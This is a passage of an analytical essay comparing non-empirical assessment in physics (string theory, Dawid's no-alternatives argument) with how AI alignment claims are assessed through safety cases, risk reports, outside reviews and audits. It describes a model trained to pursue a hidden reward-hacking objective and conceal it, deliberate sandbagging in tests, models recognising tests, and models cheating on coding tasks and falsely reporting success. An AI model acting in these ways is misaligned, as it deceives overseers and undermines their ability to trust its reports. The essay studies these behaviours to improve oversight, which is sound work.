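Here *a* is the size of the universe relative to today. Dark energy speeds up the expansion only while *w* is below −1/3. With Wong's central values of −0.85 for *w*₀ and −0.48 for *w*ₐ, the acceleration would end when the universe is about twice its present size. But the data are also consistent with a *w*ₐ of zero. If *w* stayed at −0.85, the acceleration would never end. The formula is only a convenient fit to the past, and dark energy might not follow it in the future.

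## String theory and assessment without data

The BICEP2 dispute ended when a second telescope supplied the missing data, but string theorists have no comparable instrument to wait for. String theory describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings in a space with extra dimensions curled up too small to see. It aims to combine gravity with the other forces in one quantum theory. Its most distinctive effects should appear near the Planck energy, where quantum effects of gravity become strong. That is more than 70 trillion times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful particle accelerator. The theory is also unfinished. According to *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025), nobody knows its fundamental equations of motion, so physicists cannot yet derive what they should observe from its basic principles.

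Many supporters of string theory trust it even though they cannot test it. Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, put the chance that it is correct at 98.5%, as Rovelli (2016) reports in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*. Richard Dawid, a philosopher of science who trained as a physicist, has tried to explain how scientists could have good reasons for such trust.

### Dawid's three arguments

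Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, calls a theory "viable" if its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect within stated limits, such as up to a certain energy. He gives three arguments for thinking that an untested theory is viable:

- No alternatives. Scientists have searched hard and long for another theory that solves the same problem, and have not found one.
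- Unexpected explanations. The theory explains things that nobody developed it to explain. Physicists first worked on string theory to describe the force inside atomic nuclei, for example, and later found that it included gravity.
- Past success. Earlier theories in the field with similar support tended to pass their tests. Particle physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass, for decades before experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012.

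All three arguments support a theory by supporting the same hypothesis, that very few theories can fit the existing data and still make different predictions. If the hypothesis is true, scientists will probably find no rivals, each possible theory will have to solve many problems, and the theories they do find will often be right. Dawid does not count a theory's beauty as evidence, because nobody can measure it and it involves no observation about the world.

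Dawid accepts that each argument is weak alone. Scientists may find no alternatives because they are not clever enough, but that would not easily explain a record of successful predictions. Such a record may be irrelevant to a new theory, but it is more relevant if the earlier theories also had no known rivals. And when a theory explains things it was not built to explain, this suggests that physicists understand the subject well enough for the comparison with earlier theories to be fair.

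### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that failing to find a rival raises the probability that a theory holds, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. Once we know how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about whether the theory holds.
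2. How hard the problem is does not depend on how many alternatives exist.
3. Having more alternatives never makes it likelier that scientists find none, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes the theory likelier to hold.
5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that we consider possible, the smaller number makes both the theory and the failure to find a rival strictly more likely.

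The theorem applies even to someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it.

An invented example with only two possibilities shows how it works:

| | Probability | Chance that the theory holds | Chance that nobody finds a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few alternatives exist | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Many alternatives exist | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Before the search, the probability that the theory holds is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The probability that nobody finds a rival is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. If nobody finds one, the probability that few alternatives exist rises to 0.27/0.62, or about 0.435. The probability that the theory holds then rises to 0.435 × 0.8 + 0.565 × 0.1, or about 0.40.

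With two possibilities, the increase in belief is:

*p*(1 − *p*)(*t*₁ − *t*₂)(*f*₁ − *f*₂) / *P*(*F*)

Here *p* is the initial probability of few alternatives, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the two chances that the theory holds, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two chances of finding no rival, and *P*(*F*) is the overall probability of finding none. The theorem guarantees a positive increase, but the increase can be tiny. If rivals are so hard to find that *f*₂ is 0.85 instead of 0.5, belief in the theory reaches only about 0.32.

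In practice, nobody knows how hard rivals are to find. If the two versions of the example are equally likely, the failure to find a rival raises the chance that rivals are hard to find from 50% to 58%, but raises belief in the theory only from 31% to 35%. Dawid and colleagues recognise this difficulty and hope that the record of past theories can show which explanation for the failure is better.

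The starting probabilities matter too. If the initial probability that few alternatives exist is 5% instead of 30%, the original search raises belief only from 13.5% to 16%. The philosopher Tushar Menon objects that the no-alternatives argument is significant only for implausibly tuned starting values. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that a successful research field makes suitable values plausible, so his answer again depends on the field's record.

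### Objections and replies

Rovelli, who helped develop a rival theory called loop quantum gravity, agrees that physicists have always used arguments like these to choose and develop theories, but he complains that Dawid blurs the difference between this early appraisal and the acceptance of an established theory. In Bayesian philosophy, evidence "confirms" a theory if it makes the theory any more probable, but most scientists use the word for evidence strong enough to rely on. Rovelli thinks no sensible person would trust their life to a prediction of string theory, as we all do with Newton's mechanics.

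Dawid concedes most of this. He says that such arguments have never conclusively established a theory in any science, and he expects only experiments to do so in physics. He invites readers who dislike the word "confirmation" to replace it with "assessment". The remaining disagreement is whether the arguments can justify a fairly high probability or only a decision to keep working on the theory. Ruiz de Olano examines this question in *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?*, using J. J. Sakurai's 1960 theory of the strong nuclear force. Dawid answers that the best reason to work on a theory is that it is probably viable, and that a probability can be worth knowing even if nobody ever settles the question.

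Rovelli's second objection is more damaging. String theory has "no alternatives" only under certain assumptions, and supporters of loop quantum gravity make the same claim for their theory under different assumptions. The theorem allows for this by counting only alternatives that meet a stated set of theoretical constraints, but its conclusion then cannot be more reliable than those constraints. If string theory depends on a constraint that has a 40% chance of being wrong, no search for rivals within the constraints can raise confidence in string theory above 60%.

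The three arguments support one another, but this is also a weakness. If the record of past theories turns out to be irrelevant to string theory, we lose the main reason for thinking that physicists would have found a rival if one existed. The arguments are also correlated, since they all support string theory through the claim that it has few alternatives. In the invented example, even proving that claim would raise belief in string theory only to 0.8.

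Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the theorem assumes what it is meant to prove. An empiricist who thinks that only data about a theory's subject can support it has no reason to accept the fourth assumption, which links the theory's chances to the number of alternatives. Scientists do not pick theories at random, so a theory with ten rivals need not be more likely than one with a hundred.

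He also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply some background claim. Learning that one of the five is false makes the background claim less likely, and he calculates that the probability of each of the other four should fall slightly below 10%. But his calculation counts the same evidence twice. Ordinary updating raises the probability of each of the nine remaining hypotheses to 11.1%.

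Dawid's best answer to the empiricist is in *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the journal *Inference*. In the late 1990s, two teams found an unexpected pattern in the brightness of distant exploding stars. Before physicists could conclude that the expansion of the universe was accelerating, they had to judge that no other explanation would turn up, which took several years. Dawid argues that if such judgements count when scientists interpret data, they should count for something when there are no data. This shows that the empiricist cannot avoid the reasoning altogether, but not that it is equally reliable in both cases, because astronomers could test many of the other explanations and string theorists cannot.

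In *Defend the integrity of physics*, Ellis and Silk (2014) accuse Dawid of "moving the goalposts". They want physicists to say what observation would persuade them to abandon a theory, and would not call a theory scientific if no observation could do so. They worry that a weaker standard would mislead the public and help pseudoscience. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* notes that their rule would disqualify most of the leading theories of the past 40 years.

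Dawid replies that he applies his method only to theories that should make testable predictions once physicists understand them fully. Each later test of such a theory also tests the method, because a failure would reduce trust in the arguments that had supported the theory. He admits that an unobservable multiverse lacks this safeguard. In his published response, Ellis accepts that Dawid "makes a good case" for building up support before any observations, and agrees with him about the multiverse.

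### The missing superpartners

String theory implies supersymmetry, the idea that every known type of particle has a partner, called a superpartner. From the late 1980s, many physicists expected colliders to find superpartners, because light ones would explain several puzzles at once, including dark matter. The LHC has found none. Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, put the lower limits on their masses very roughly at 3 trillion electronvolts for superpartners that interact through the strong nuclear force and 0.5 trillion for the others.

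They also calculated how much this should change the beliefs of physicists with different attitudes. Their moderate physicist first assumes that one in 40 theories as promising as low-energy supersymmetry is viable, then updates on evidence such as the way the strengths of three forces appear to converge at high energy.

| Attitude | Belief before the LHC | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 82% | 61% |
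| Moderate | 69% | 54% |
| Pessimist | 22% | 19% |

The declines are small partly because the LHC also found a Higgs boson as light as supersymmetry predicts. But they also depend heavily on the assumption that colliders had a 50% chance of finding nothing even if low-energy supersymmetry was right. If that chance was only 10%, as a physicist who had confidently expected a discovery should have said, the moderate's belief falls to about 19%.

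Rovelli thinks the missing superpartners should dramatically lower belief in string theory itself. This is probably too strong, because string theory does not seem to require superpartners light enough for the LHC to produce. But he also lists other failed predictions by string theorists, including a negative cosmological constant (the measured value is positive) and black holes at the LHC. Supporters who would have counted confirmation of these predictions as a success for the theory should count their failure as at least a small setback.

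In a recent essay, *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid acknowledges that string theorists in the 1990s were too confident about completing the theory. Many now defend their work as worth pursuing rather than as probably correct. He maintains that the arguments for the theory's viability "don't look weaker today than 25 years ago". By his method, another 25 years without a better rival should strengthen the case for string theory a little. But decades of work without a complete theory suggest that the problem is extremely hard, which would make the lack of rivals weaker evidence for string theory.

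### What the method needs

The argument from past success works only if the record includes the failures. Suppose historians remember ten untested theories that had no known rivals, eight of which later passed their tests. The success rate looks like 80%. If they have forgotten another 15 that failed, the true rate is 32%.

Failures in particle physics include the simplest "grand unified" theory, SU(5), which Ellis and Silk cite as a beautiful theory that experiments proved wrong. Grand unified theories predict that protons eventually decay, and many physicists were shocked when experimenters reported in 1983 that they had seen no decays. Dawid and Wells explain that theorists had greatly understated the uncertainty in their predictions.

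The successes need scrutiny as well. In *String Theory and Post-Empiricism* (2014), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that the Higgs boson is a poor precedent, because precise tests of the rest of the standard model had already provided much indirect evidence for it. String theory has no comparable support. Huggett (2014), in a review of Dawid's book *String Theory and the Scientific Method*, asks whether string theory has changed too much for the record of earlier particle physics to count in its favor.

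The lack of rivals to string theory counts in its favour only if physicists have seriously searched for them. Young physicists may choose the most popular theory for its job prospects, and if most do, the lack of alternatives partly reflects hiring. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the absence of rivals* that how likely a theory is to have undiscovered rivals depends crucially on social and historical factors, such as the structure of scientific communities. In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), the physicist Daniele Oriti concludes that a field needs competing theories most when tests are scarce. Dawid (2020) agrees in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* that his method is a reason to pursue rival programmes, not to suppress them. String theorists who want to strengthen their case therefore need to support work on rival theories.

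Finally, the assessors should include people who do not already believe the theory. Woit accepts that physicists need ways to judge ideas without experiments, but he sees no protection against wishful thinking and groupthink in Dawid's proposal. Physicists who lose faith in string theory may leave the field, which would make those who remain a biased sample.

The method can at least lead to a negative conclusion. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid applied it to Modified Newtonian Dynamics, which explains the rotation of galaxies by changing the laws of motion instead of adding dark matter, and concluded that the arguments for the proposal fail. But most cosmologists already doubted the proposal, and Dawid had devised the method himself. A harder test would have outsiders assess a range of theories that experiments will soon test, and publish their probabilities before the results come in.

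## How claims about AI alignment are assessed now

Alignment researchers have far more data than string theorists because they can experiment on existing AI models. But none of these experiments directly tests how a more capable future system would behave, so developers build an indirect case for each system, and outsiders review it. Other researchers test whether the methods behind these cases can detect real problems, and two international panels summarise what the field knows.

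### Safety cases

The most formal kind of indirect case is the safety case, which engineers have long written for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. It consists of a claim about what is safe and for what use, evidence in the form of test results and other records, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

A developer might claim, for example, that a model cannot run a large fraud without human help. The argument would be that such a fraud requires opening bank accounts and keeping up a false identity for weeks, and that the model can do neither. The evidence would be that the model failed at both in tests, even after specialists tried to get its best performance. A reviewer can challenge the claim, the argument and the evidence separately. The claim may be too narrow, since it ignores criminals who would work with the model. The argument may overlook a fraud that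 needs neither skill, and the tests may understate the model's ability.

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops being true as models become more capable.

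A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

### How Anthropic's risk reports reach a conclusion

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now publishes risk reports built in much the same way. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was published in October 2025 as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. It concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic said it expected to publish a report every three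 to six months.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes three claims. The first is that experience with earlier models and the incentives in training give little reason to expect the model to have dangerous goals. The second is that tests before release found none. The third, which supports the second, is that the model could not have undermined those tests, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks.

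Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much longer, at 186 pages. It covers misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part mainly concerns two models that existed on 15 July, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal one called "Model 2". Anthropic divides the risk by the kind of misalignment:

| Kind of misalignment | Claim about the problem | Claim about the safeguards |
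|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and present in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent one |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent one |

Two further claims are that Anthropic has considered enough routes to catastrophe, and that the risk of someone deliberately building in misalignment is low.

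Most of this depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's checks undetected. Much of the evidence for the other claims is that nobody has seen severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if someone would have noticed it. Anthropic's reasoning is sounder than Team B's, which treated the lack of evidence for a Soviet submarine detector as grounds for suspicion. But Anthropic's reasoning needs a good estimate of how often the checks would miss a problem.

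Anthropic gives four reasons for rating the second kind of misalignment "very unlikely". It has not appeared in earlier models. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to notice. Training probably did not produce it in the new models, and the pre-release assessment did not find it. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The IPCC similarly combined several lines of evidence to rule out a very high climate sensitivity. In both cases, the stronger conclusion is justified only if the lines of evidence are partly independent.

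Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Models might be better at hiding misbehaviour than it believes, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is an odd choice because the document is about whether Claude models can be trusted.

Critics and supporters both value the detail in these reports. In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the August report moderately good news and admits he was sceptical of such reports at first. But this verdict assumes that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst.

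### METR's reviews

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, is the main outside reviewer of these reports. Its role resembles JASON's in reviewing work on nuclear warheads. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, along with other internal material (METR 2025). METR staff thought this was much closer to the scrutiny they wanted, but warned that their review practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

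METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly. METR was more critical of the February report's section on whether Claude could automate research and development. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this.

One weak point was Anthropic's survey of its staff about their use of the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own test results.

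That verdict separates whether a conclusion is right from whether the stated evidence supports it, two questions that reviewers often merge. But outsiders could not fully repeat the review, because the report relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that Anthropic had not published. METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave them out.

The terms of review have varied. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some details of method after the company's comments. Even so, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is less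 independent than an IPCC reviewer, whose comments become public whether or not the authors like them.

### The factor of two

METR had far better access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for alignment because faster progress leaves less time to find a problem in one model before the next arrives. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, though the company let them use its models for free.

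Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

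Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two, so even the difference between 1.97 and 2 can matter. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

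METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the wider findings. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The part of the evidence that METR could publish comes from a score that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
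|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of method. That choice matters at least as much, as it did in the disputed study of climate damage. METR said it would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

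### The redactions

METR based its judgement on more than these benchmarks, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

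Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. The company's reason is plausible, since a guide to speeding up AI research would be valuable to competitors and publishing it could worsen the danger METR was investigating. But the same rule lets a company withhold evidence that would embarrass it, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a redaction without trusting the reviewer.

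METR's independence was limited in other ways. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

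In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Another option is a review by people with security clearances, like those who check the warhead assessments. This would help the government more than the public, which has much the same complaint about JASON's letter on ageing plutonium.

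Reviewing one company at a time also makes it hard to tell which problems companies share. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside each company over the same month. As in a climate model intercomparison, one outside group put similar questions to every participant, but the companies did not run a shared set of experiments on their models.

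### Exercises with a planted objective

A risk report that relies on finding no sign of misalignment needs evidence that the investigation would have found misalignment if it were present. Researchers can get some of this evidence by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking other people to discover it. DESI's analysts checked their blinding scheme in a similar way, using simulated galaxies with a shift that someone else knew but they did not.

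Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in March 2025. They started from a common training method in which a second AI system, called a "reward model", scores a model's answers. Reward models have flaws, so the model being trained could learn to pursue high scores instead of helping users.

The team created such a model by first training it on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it does not belong. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. The model went on to exploit the flaws left out of this second step too, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

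Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to find it. Three succeeded, one of them in about 90 minutes. These three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would.

Four attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate. If we treat them as equal trials and start by considering every rate equally likely, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 95%. The trials were also not equal, because the teams had different access. In addition, the training data contained documents that openly described the flaws, whereas an objective that arose by accident might not be described in the training data.

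Later exercises have used more models and automated the search. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent investigating the same model found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These rates help show how much a clean result is worth. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm:

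| Chance that the audit finds a real objective | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 75% | 2.7% |

A single automated audit that finds nothing should therefore hardly change the auditor's mind.

AuditBench, released in 2026, is a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. It lets researchers compare auditing tools on the same problems. In tests on these models, some tools that worked well by themselves did not help an AI agent that used them to investigate. Models that had learned the hidden behaviour from invented documents were also easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, so testing a method on only one kind of model would give a misleading idea of how well it worked.

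The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise on "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably tell which. A little extra training on the task consistently brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The institute published the failure in December 2025, and this result is more useful to someone writing a safety case than another success would have been.

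Developers like these exercises because alignment research otherwise has few right answers to score against. The main objection is that people chose and planted the objectives, and one that developed during ordinary training might be vaguer or stored differently inside the model. Researchers still have to judge how far auditors' success rate on planted objectives applies to natural ones.

### Two international reports

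Governments also want to know what the whole field has established, much as they do in climate science. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025, which released its first report in July 2026.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN scientific panel |
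|---|---|---|
| Authors | Over 100 experts contributed, under Bengio | 40 members serving in a personal capacity |
| Governments' role | More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers, who commented on drafts | The General Assembly appointed the members |
| Control of the text | The chair and writers | The panel |
| Speed | About a year after the first edition | About five months after the members' appointment |

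Neither arrangement gives governments the line-by-line approval they have over an IPCC summary. This makes both reports faster and protects their authors from political bargaining, but governments find it easier to ignore a text they never agreed to. At the IPCC's pace, most of the AI models a report discussed would be obsolete before it appeared. Bengio's team found even a year between reports too long and published two shorter updates in October and November 2025.

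The International AI Safety Report focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI. The UN panel has a broader task that includes benefits and social effects but excludes military uses. Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The General Assembly allowed at most two panel members to share a nationality or employer, which helps protect against bias common to people from the same country or organization. The five-month schedule leaves little time for outside review and has no obvious equivalent to the IPCC's two rounds of expert comments.

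On contested questions, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes the disagreement instead of presenting a negotiated joint position. It reports, for example, that experts differ greatly over how likely people are to lose control of AI. This approach avoids pressure to converge on a cautious middle view. But the report expresses uncertainty mostly in ordinary prose, without a scale like the IPCC's for likelihood and confidence. The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI does not require such a scale either.

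Earlier proposals focused more on speed and independence than on wording. In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended an annual report that would identify areas of scientific agreement and open questions, along with quarterly research digests and special reports on emerging risks. The same year, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues proposed two separate tracks in a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment. The UN would use its broad membership to cover AI as a whole, while independent scientists would examine the risks of advanced AI in more depth.

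The two reports now roughly follow that division. However, the UN's broad membership has not produced full agreement. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most leading AI companies are based, voted against and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

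## Which practices carry over to AI alignment, and where they break down

AI developers already write safety cases and let outsiders review them. Other checks from climate science, intelligence analysis, weapons certification and cosmology could also work for alignment. Some of them, though, depend on conditions that alignment lacks, such as accepted equations or a design that has already passed a full test.

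### Common experiments

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent so far to a climate model intercomparison. AI institutes and similar offices from the European Commission and eight countries, including Singapore, Britain and Kenya, gave AI agents the same tasks and scored them by common rules. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and the other hacking. Each part tested only two models as agents, because the main aim was to improve the method.

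The exercise exposed faults that someone who saw only the scores would have blamed on the models. On one set of hacking puzzles, 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of a problem in the test environment. The instructions for one puzzle were to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file's real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

Even an accurate score can be misleading. When a harmless task contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agents resisted it better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were worse at following any instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

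A common set of alignment experiments might include a search for a planted objective and tests for honesty and deliberate underperformance. Every developer would run them on each new model with the same settings and publish the results in the same format. Anthropic and OpenAI took a step in this direction in 2025 by jointly evaluating their public models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but some of OpenAI's were more willing than others to help with misuse.

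*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, describes the first guidance completed by an international network of AI institutes on keeping evaluation settings and scoring comparable. Full openness would be harder than in climate science, because a model may learn the answers if published tests end up in its training data. The Canadian institute therefore recommends explaining the method but withholding sensitive details.

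Agreement between developers would be weaker evidence than it looked, since they train similar models on similar data. Even if none of them found a problem, their results would describe only how the models behaved in the tests.

### Defined terms for risk

In its August risk report, Anthropic calls one kind of severe misalignment "very unlikely" to exist. That phrase means 5 to 20% on the US intelligence scale and 0 to 10% on the IPCC's. Anthropic may have meant a much smaller probability, but a reader couldn't learn that from either scale.

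A scale for AI risk would need steps well below 1%. It would also need a rule for weak evidence, which the IPCC's scale lacks. Developers could adopt the proposal that Helgeson, Bradley and Hill made for the IPCC, and give more than one range for the same risk. With invented numbers, a developer might write:

> We have medium confidence that the chance of a hidden objective is below 2%, and high confidence that it is below 10%. Our audits find about 40% of planted objectives, but we do not know whether they would find one that arose naturally as often.

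A government deciding whether to let the model run a power grid could then use the 10% figure. But the wording would not make either number correct, and IPCC authors often misapplied their own terms even after years of using them.

### Reviewers who look for planted errors

Bowkis and colleagues propose a form of adversarial review that produces a score. One team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to catch them with the help of AI.

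Suppose the first team plants 20 errors, and the reviewers catch 16 of them along with eight real errors. If they catch real errors at the same 80% rate, the papers contained about ten, and two remain. But if real errors are harder to spot and the reviewers catch only 40%, the papers contained 20 real errors, and 12 remain. The exercise measures how well reviewers find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

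Critics reviewing an actual model would need to be free to conclude that the developer had overstated or understated the risk, and the developer would need to answer each objection in public. The critics would also need access to the evidence. Outsiders found the false collapse in Uzbekistan's economy because the data and code were public, but an AI company usually holds the unreleased model and the internal tests, and has the power to redact.

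### Margins against a threshold

Margins are most useful for claims about what a model can do. In a hypothetical case, a model could cause serious damage only by completing 40 steps in a row undetected by a monitoring system. In tests it completes 10, so the margin is 30 steps. If the testers might have underestimated its ability by as much as 12 steps, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.5. A new model that completes 25 steps has a margin of 15, so with the same uncertainty its ratio is 1.25.

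Someone would have to justify the figure of 40, and there may be a shorter route to the same damage. The model could also do badly on purpose to make its margin look wide, and the UK AI Security Institute's auditors could not reliably detect this. It is hard to define any threshold for claims about a model's aims, because nobody knows what score on an honesty test would be high enough to trust a model with something important.

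Warhead designers start from a design that exploded as intended when tested, and assess how far ageing has changed the warheads built from it. An AI developer can argue that a new model differs only slightly from the last one, but nobody tested the last one in a situation where it could have caused a catastrophe. A long series of small changes could therefore add up to a large departure from a model that was never shown to be safe.

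### Forecasts that researchers can score

Alignment researchers can make many forecasts that resolve within weeks. Before testing a new model, for example, they could predict how often it will cheat on coding tasks that have no honest solution. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from earlier in 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on such tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

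Someone who predicts these rates well probably understands something about how training shapes behaviour. But a good Brier score on common misbehaviour would be weak evidence that they can predict an event with a probability of one in 1,000, or the behaviour of a model that hides its misbehaviour.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether AI agents can predict groups of related events. Suppose two monitoring methods each have a 10% chance of failing on a new model. The chance that both fail is 1% if the failures are independent, but could be close to 10% if they have the same cause. A forecaster could therefore be perfectly calibrated about each method and still misjudge the chance of losing both by nearly a factor of ten. Scoring the joint forecasts would test whether agents can estimate this combined risk, which is the skill a safety assessment needs most.

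### Blind analysis

An organiser could run a blind analysis by mixing transcripts from a new model with transcripts from older models, some of which have a planted flaw. Analysts would settle their scoring rules before learning which model produced each transcript. They would then have less opportunity to look for mistakes only in results they disliked.

The organiser would need to hide the names from any AI systems that helped with the analysis. This may be difficult because models can sometimes identify an author from subtle clues, as Bowkis and colleagues note. Blinding also can't show whether the test measures the right thing, just as it would not have corrected BICEP2's estimate of the dust.

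Ideally, the model under test should also be blind to the experiment's purpose. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI research agent that reveals the purpose to the model by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

### A subject that may recognise the test

Climate science is the obvious precedent for common experiments, but its models share well-tested physics, such as the conservation of energy. Researchers can also check them against instrument records and evidence of ancient climates. Alignment researchers have no accepted equations that connect a system's training to its aims, and they can observe only systems less capable than the ones that worry them.

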